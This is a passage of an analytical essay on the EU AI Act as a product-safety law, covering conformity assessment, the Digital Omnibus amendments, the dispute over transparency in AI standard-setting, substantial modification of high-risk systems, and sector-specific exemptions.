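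EU toy law is stricter, since a toy maker without a suitable harmonised standard must go to a notified body. The seller of a hiring tool in the same position decides for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether the tool achieves it. A market surveillance authority can disagree later, but by then employers may have used the tool on thousands of applicants.

The rules for biometric systems, which cover remote biometric identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition, are closer to those for toys. A provider may choose self-assessment only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. If neither exists, or the provider has applied them only in part, a notified body must examine both the quality management system and the technical documentation. If the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, the notified body is needed only for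 the restricted part. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place.

If the rules had applied in October 2026, the maker of an emotion-recognition system would have needed an outside assessment, because EN 18286 alone was not enough. For some companies, such as one that builds a biometric system on its own general-purpose model, the Omnibus made the AI Office responsible for the assessment. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, must entrust the work to notified bodies, which the provider pays.

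AI in Annex I products is assessed under the procedure in the law that already governs the product, with Articles 8 to 15 added to the assessment. The Omnibus clarifies that a manufacturer need not use a notified body just because its product contains high-risk AI. If the product law allows self-assessment for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards, they can still use it, but only if they have also applied harmonised standards or common specifications covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Until the missing standards are available, the maker of an AI-controlled toy cannot meet that condition, even if it has followed every toy standard.

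Notified bodies that already work under these product laws can also assess the AI requirements if their existing approval shows that they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission must request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and a product law together. According to the Omnibus's recitals, the new standards should build on harmonised standards already cited under both laws, so they are likely to come later still.

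Even without an AI standard, a high-risk AI system can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirement through the Cyber Resilience Act route in Article 42(3), provided that the maker's declaration of conformity under that Act covers the requirement. The Cyber Resilience Act is also at an early stage. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* dates the first supporting standard to 18 November 2026.

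## Does AI fit product-safety law?

The first argument for regulating AI as a product is that it supports the single market. A company that sells a hiring tool in Portugal can sell it in Finland with the same technical file, instead of complying with a different automated recruitment law in each country. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, describe the AI Act as "horizontal rules" that give people a consistent level of protection.

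Broad requirements leave room for the technology to change. The European Commission values the standards bodies' work because it reflects the state of the art and a consensus between industry and societal groups. The EU already has notified bodies, market surveillance authorities and a CE marking that companies understand. Under the Omnibus, an organisation that assesses products under several EU laws has to apply only once to assess their AI as well.

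These advantages depend on AI resembling other products in four ways. Lawmakers must be able to specify what they are protecting before a system goes on sale. The remaining details must be technical ones that standards bodies can properly fill in. The system in use must stay the same as the one assessed, and one list of requirements must suit every sector.

### Can the law specify rights before sale?

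A small toy part endangers any young child in much the same way, so testers can use a metal cylinder to check whether a part is a choking hazard. The AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, which Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls unprecedented among product-safety laws of this kind. The legal scholars Marco Almada and Nicolas Petit refer to the difficulty of combining these aims in the title of their article on the Act, *Between the rock of product safety and the hard place of fundamental rights*.

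Whether a system violates a right often depends on who uses it and why. Suppose a tool scores applicants' physical fitness and most people over 50 fail. Under EU equality law, an employer might be able to justify that result when hiring firefighters, but hardly when hiring accountants. The provider could limit the tool's intended purpose to recruiting firefighters, but the justification would still depend on what each fire service needs its staff to do.

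Countries can also give the same right different weight. As Ho-Dac notes, the Court of Justice brought fundamental rights into the law of free movement case by case. In *Omega* (2004), it let the German city of Bonn ban a laser game that simulated killing people, on grounds of human dignity, although the equipment came from a British company that sold it lawfully at home. The Court did not require every member state to share Germany's view of dignity. A CE marking, by contrast, is supposed to settle whether a product is acceptable for the whole EU.

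Ho-Dac, a law professor who also volunteers on France's AI standards committee, nevertheless argues that standards should deal with rights, because the main risks of some AI systems are risks to rights and a standard on reducing risk cannot ignore them. This is persuasive for harms that show up in test data. For example, the provider of a hiring tool can discover before selling it that the tool misses suitable older applicants more often than suitable younger ones. But Ho-Dac also found that the drafts of the Act and of the first standardisation request linked standards to rights without explaining how the committees should connect the two.

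Because some harms depend on context, Article 27 of the Act requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They must describe who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if harm occurs. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A city council that buys a hiring tool must do the assessment, but a supermarket chain that buys the same tool does not have to. Data protection law may require the supermarket to do a separate assessment centred on its use of personal data.

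Article 77 gives public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, access to the documentation that providers keep under the Act. If the documents don't show whether a breach has occurred, these bodies can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of the system. Under the Omnibus, they now request documents through that authority too, and it should respond without undue delay. They can still question a company directly where other laws allow it. These powers could show that a tool discriminates, but usually only after it has rejected people.

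The Commission could also adopt common specifications if the standards neglect fundamental rights. This would put a public institution in charge of the text, but its officials would face the same difficulty of writing down in advance what depends on context. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any common specifications for the Act. It preferred to consider guidance to fill gaps, and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

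### Who makes the value choices?

Someone has to decide how many suitable applicants a hiring tool may miss, and critics object to leaving such decisions to private committees in which industry has strong influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors corporate lobbying, investigated the membership of JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI standards. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight. It described AI standard-setting as "heavily unbalanced and dominated by a few large companies".

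The European Commission disputes this. In its February 2026 reply to the Ombudsman, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence, because the results sit on an online platform that requires a login, and the Commission itself holds no official statistics on whom the experts represent. The platform shows only which national standards body appointed each expert. "Independents" could include consultants with corporate clients, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory wanted consultants to disclose their clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to attend meetings and write text.

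Two judgments of the Court of Justice have made harmonised standards more legally significant. The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from an Irish dispute over defective stone used in a building. The Court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Official Journal has published its reference, even though a private body wrote it, and that the Court can therefore interpret it. It also expected the Commission to subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring".

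In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profit organisations asked the Commission for copies of harmonised standards, including several on toys. The Court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must have free access to the law. The Commission accepts that it must now disclose any standard that forms part of EU law. EN 18286, the quality management standard, should therefore have been available on request since its citation in October 2026.

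Corporate Europe Observatory argued that if standards are law, the people who write them should work as openly as lawmakers. It asked for meeting minutes, the experts' affiliations, and rules on balance like those for the Commission's own expert groups. The European Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect, so the judgment on access does not apply to drafting. It also said that releasing working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, and that the expert-group rules, which require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, would exclude the companies that build AI and deprive the committee of their expertise.

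The point about expertise is a good argument against excluding companies, but not against requiring experts to publish who employs them, since that rule would exclude nobody. The European Ombudsman's letter of 30 April, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), pointed out that the Court had ruled on access to finished standards and had taken no position on access to minutes or lists of participants.

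The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the official summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency, and the announcement two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026), led with that request. Her finding covers only the Commission's conduct, not whether a standards committee should decide how much error or bias is tolerable.

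Defenders also reply that standards are voluntary. This is truer of hiring tools than of toys, because a toy maker that ignores the standards must go to a notified body, while a hiring-tool provider that does so need not. Even so, inspectors are likely to judge alternative methods against the published standard, and few providers will want to argue from scratch that their level of accuracy is appropriate.

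The Commission reviews standards closely. In early 2026, seven of its officials were registered in JTC 21 as non-voting observers. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had gone through all the draft AI standards and found problems with their scope, structure, level of detail and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard, as a way of meeting Article 17, because it rests on a different idea of risk. But the Commission also holds that it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that satisfies the law. When the law asks only for "appropriate" accuracy, officials have little basis for rejecting a permissive standard.

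The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards shows how closely the system is modelled on physical goods. One criterion says that a standard should set requirements for a product's design and properties, not for a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 mostly sets requirements for the company, as Article 17 requires, so the criterion can't have been much help in assessing it.

Public-interest groups do take part in drafting the standards. ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, chairs the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade unions €366,000, but that money covers their work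 on standards for every kind of product. The Commission's evaluation found that such groups still struggle with the length of the process and the cost of taking part. They can debate a draft, but the national standards bodies vote on it.

As a further safeguard, member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a standard after it has been cited. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. In October 2026 the Commission also proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 law on European standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of the think tank OpenForum Europe. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) gives the proposal's aims as faster standards and more representation for smaller companies, but neither would do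 much for job applicants or patients.

### When does an updated system become a new one?

An assessment before sale is less useful if the product changes substantially afterwards. Every toy of a given model leaves the factory more or less identical to the one tested, but providers of AI systems retrain them, patch them and replace their components while people are using them.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) gives the example of a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. An outbreak of respiratory disease hits older people hardest, and the patients no longer resemble those in the training data. The provider retrains the model overnight for about a month. It also adds constraints to reduce disparities between age groups, and a feature that describes what would have changed a patient's priority. The hospital's own engineers also alter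 the system, through an interface that the provider does not oversee. Accuracy stays stable, but the explanations become so circular that doctors can no longer use them with families. The provider insists that this is the same system, while many clinicians want a full reassessment.

The Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified after sale. A change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with Articles 8 to 15 or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, the provider can avoid a new assessment by specifying the changes in advance and describing them in the technical documentation.

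The rule only partly settles whether the hospital's system needs a new assessment. Routine retraining doesn't need one if the provider planned it and set limits on it beforehand. The new fairness constraints and explanations were a response to an unexpected outbreak, so they were probably not in the plan. They count as a substantial modification only if they affect compliance. They could do so even if accuracy is stable, since useless explanations may undermine transparency and human oversight. If the hospital's engineers made a substantial modification themselves, Article 25 would make the hospital the provider, with all of a provider's duties.

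Ferrario proposes a stricter test from the philosophy of artefacts. A system remains the same over time if it keeps its technical function, its "trustworthiness profile" and its "trustworthiness level". The profile is the set of commitments, on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation, that define proper functioning. The level measures how well the system meets them. By this test, the triage system probably became a different system when the provider added new fairness and explanation features, unless the original commitments had allowed for them.

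The test is useful because it requires a provider to list what must stay constant. As a legal rule it would be too strict, since even a small improvement in the trustworthiness level would produce a different system. The level also combines many qualities in one number, so better accuracy could hide worse treatment of older patients. The Act's own criterion, whether the change affects compliance, is more practical, though it depends on vague words such as "appropriate".

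Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time are the same. In another example, a vendor offers two airports face-recognition systems with equal accuracy but different speeds, and charges much more for the faster one. The buyers consider them the same product for their purposes, but the vendor disagrees. The main safety question is whether test results or an incident report for one system also apply to the other. Ferrario recommends that providers describe the intended purpose more precisely and report performance in a standard form, which would help an inspector make that comparison.

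A weakness in the rule on substantial modification is that the provider applies it first. The seller of a hiring tool, for example, decides whether an update is large enough to require another self-assessment, and has an interest in deciding that it isn't. A market surveillance authority can overrule the seller, but only if it learns of the update.

Unlike a toy, a hiring tool may run on a general-purpose model that another company supplies over the internet. An update to that model can change how the tool ranks applicants even if the tool's provider has not changed its own code. The definition of substantial modification covers a change to the system no matter who makes it, so the provider cannot simply blame its supplier. The provider can ask for a fixed version of the model and test each replacement before switching, but when the supplier retires the old version, the provider may have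 to repeat its assessment on a timetable it did not choose.

Post-market monitoring is meant to catch what the initial assessment misses. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, and to check that it still complies. The Commission was going to impose a common template for the monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Lawmakers wanted to let providers fit the plan to their own organisation. Without a mandatory template, though, authorities will find it harder to compare providers' monitoring, which matters most for systems that no outside body examined before sale.

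### Does one list suit every sector?

Lawmakers have already loosened this part of the design. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections. For products in Section A, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, Articles 8 to 15 apply alongside the product's own law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft, the AI requirements are meant to apply through that law instead. In the Omnibus, lawmakers moved machinery from Section A to Section B, citing the sector's "specific nature" and the concern that two overlapping laws might otherwise apply to the same machine.

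The move is supposed to preserve the content of the requirements through new rules in the machinery regulation. These rules must apply by 2 August 2028, when the Act's own duties begin for other Annex I products. They must reflect Articles 8 to 15 and the Act's provisions on quality management, stored logs, post-market monitoring and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may use those written for the AI Act to gain a presumption of conformity. A robot maker could therefore follow much the same standard as before under a different law.

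The new Article 2(13) creates a similar option for products that remain in Section A. The Commission may limit specific duties in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 where a product law already gives equivalent or higher protection, as long as the overall level of protection does not fall. The Commission, rather than the manufacturer, decides which systems and duties are covered and on what conditions. It has to do so in delegated acts due by 2 August 2027, and manufacturers would then have a year to adjust.

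Equivalence will be hard to judge. Medical device law has demanding rules on clinical performance, which might match what Article 15 requires on accuracy. They less clearly match what Article 10 requires on bias in training data, because a device can perform well on average but badly for a minority of patients. If the Commission compares the laws one duty at a time, as Article 2(13) suggests, it could remove the duty on accuracy and keep the one on bias.

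Recital 37 of the Omnibus also justifies the common list. Under the recital, Articles 8 to 15 address risks inherent to AI, including bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness, attacks by third parties and a lack of transparency. They therefore complement product laws "without duplicating them". Companies can include the AI checks in their existing risk and quality systems, and the Commission must publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to do so.

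Recital 37's claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, which moves machinery partly because of overlaps and gives the Commission a power to remove duplicated duties. The claim is more convincing for older product laws, most of which were written without training data in mind. As sectors add their own AI rules, duplication becomes more likely and the case for exemptions grows. But each exemption reduces the benefit of having a single law. A company that sells the same camera software for factory robots and surgical equipment may have to follow two increasingly different sets of AI rules.

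Neither change helps with the sensitive uses in Annex III, where the differences between systems are probably greatest. Article 2(13) covers only AI in regulated products, and exam grading and recruitment have no product law that could take over the Act's requirements. The same general requirements on accuracy, data and oversight will have to work for systems used in schools, banks and border control.
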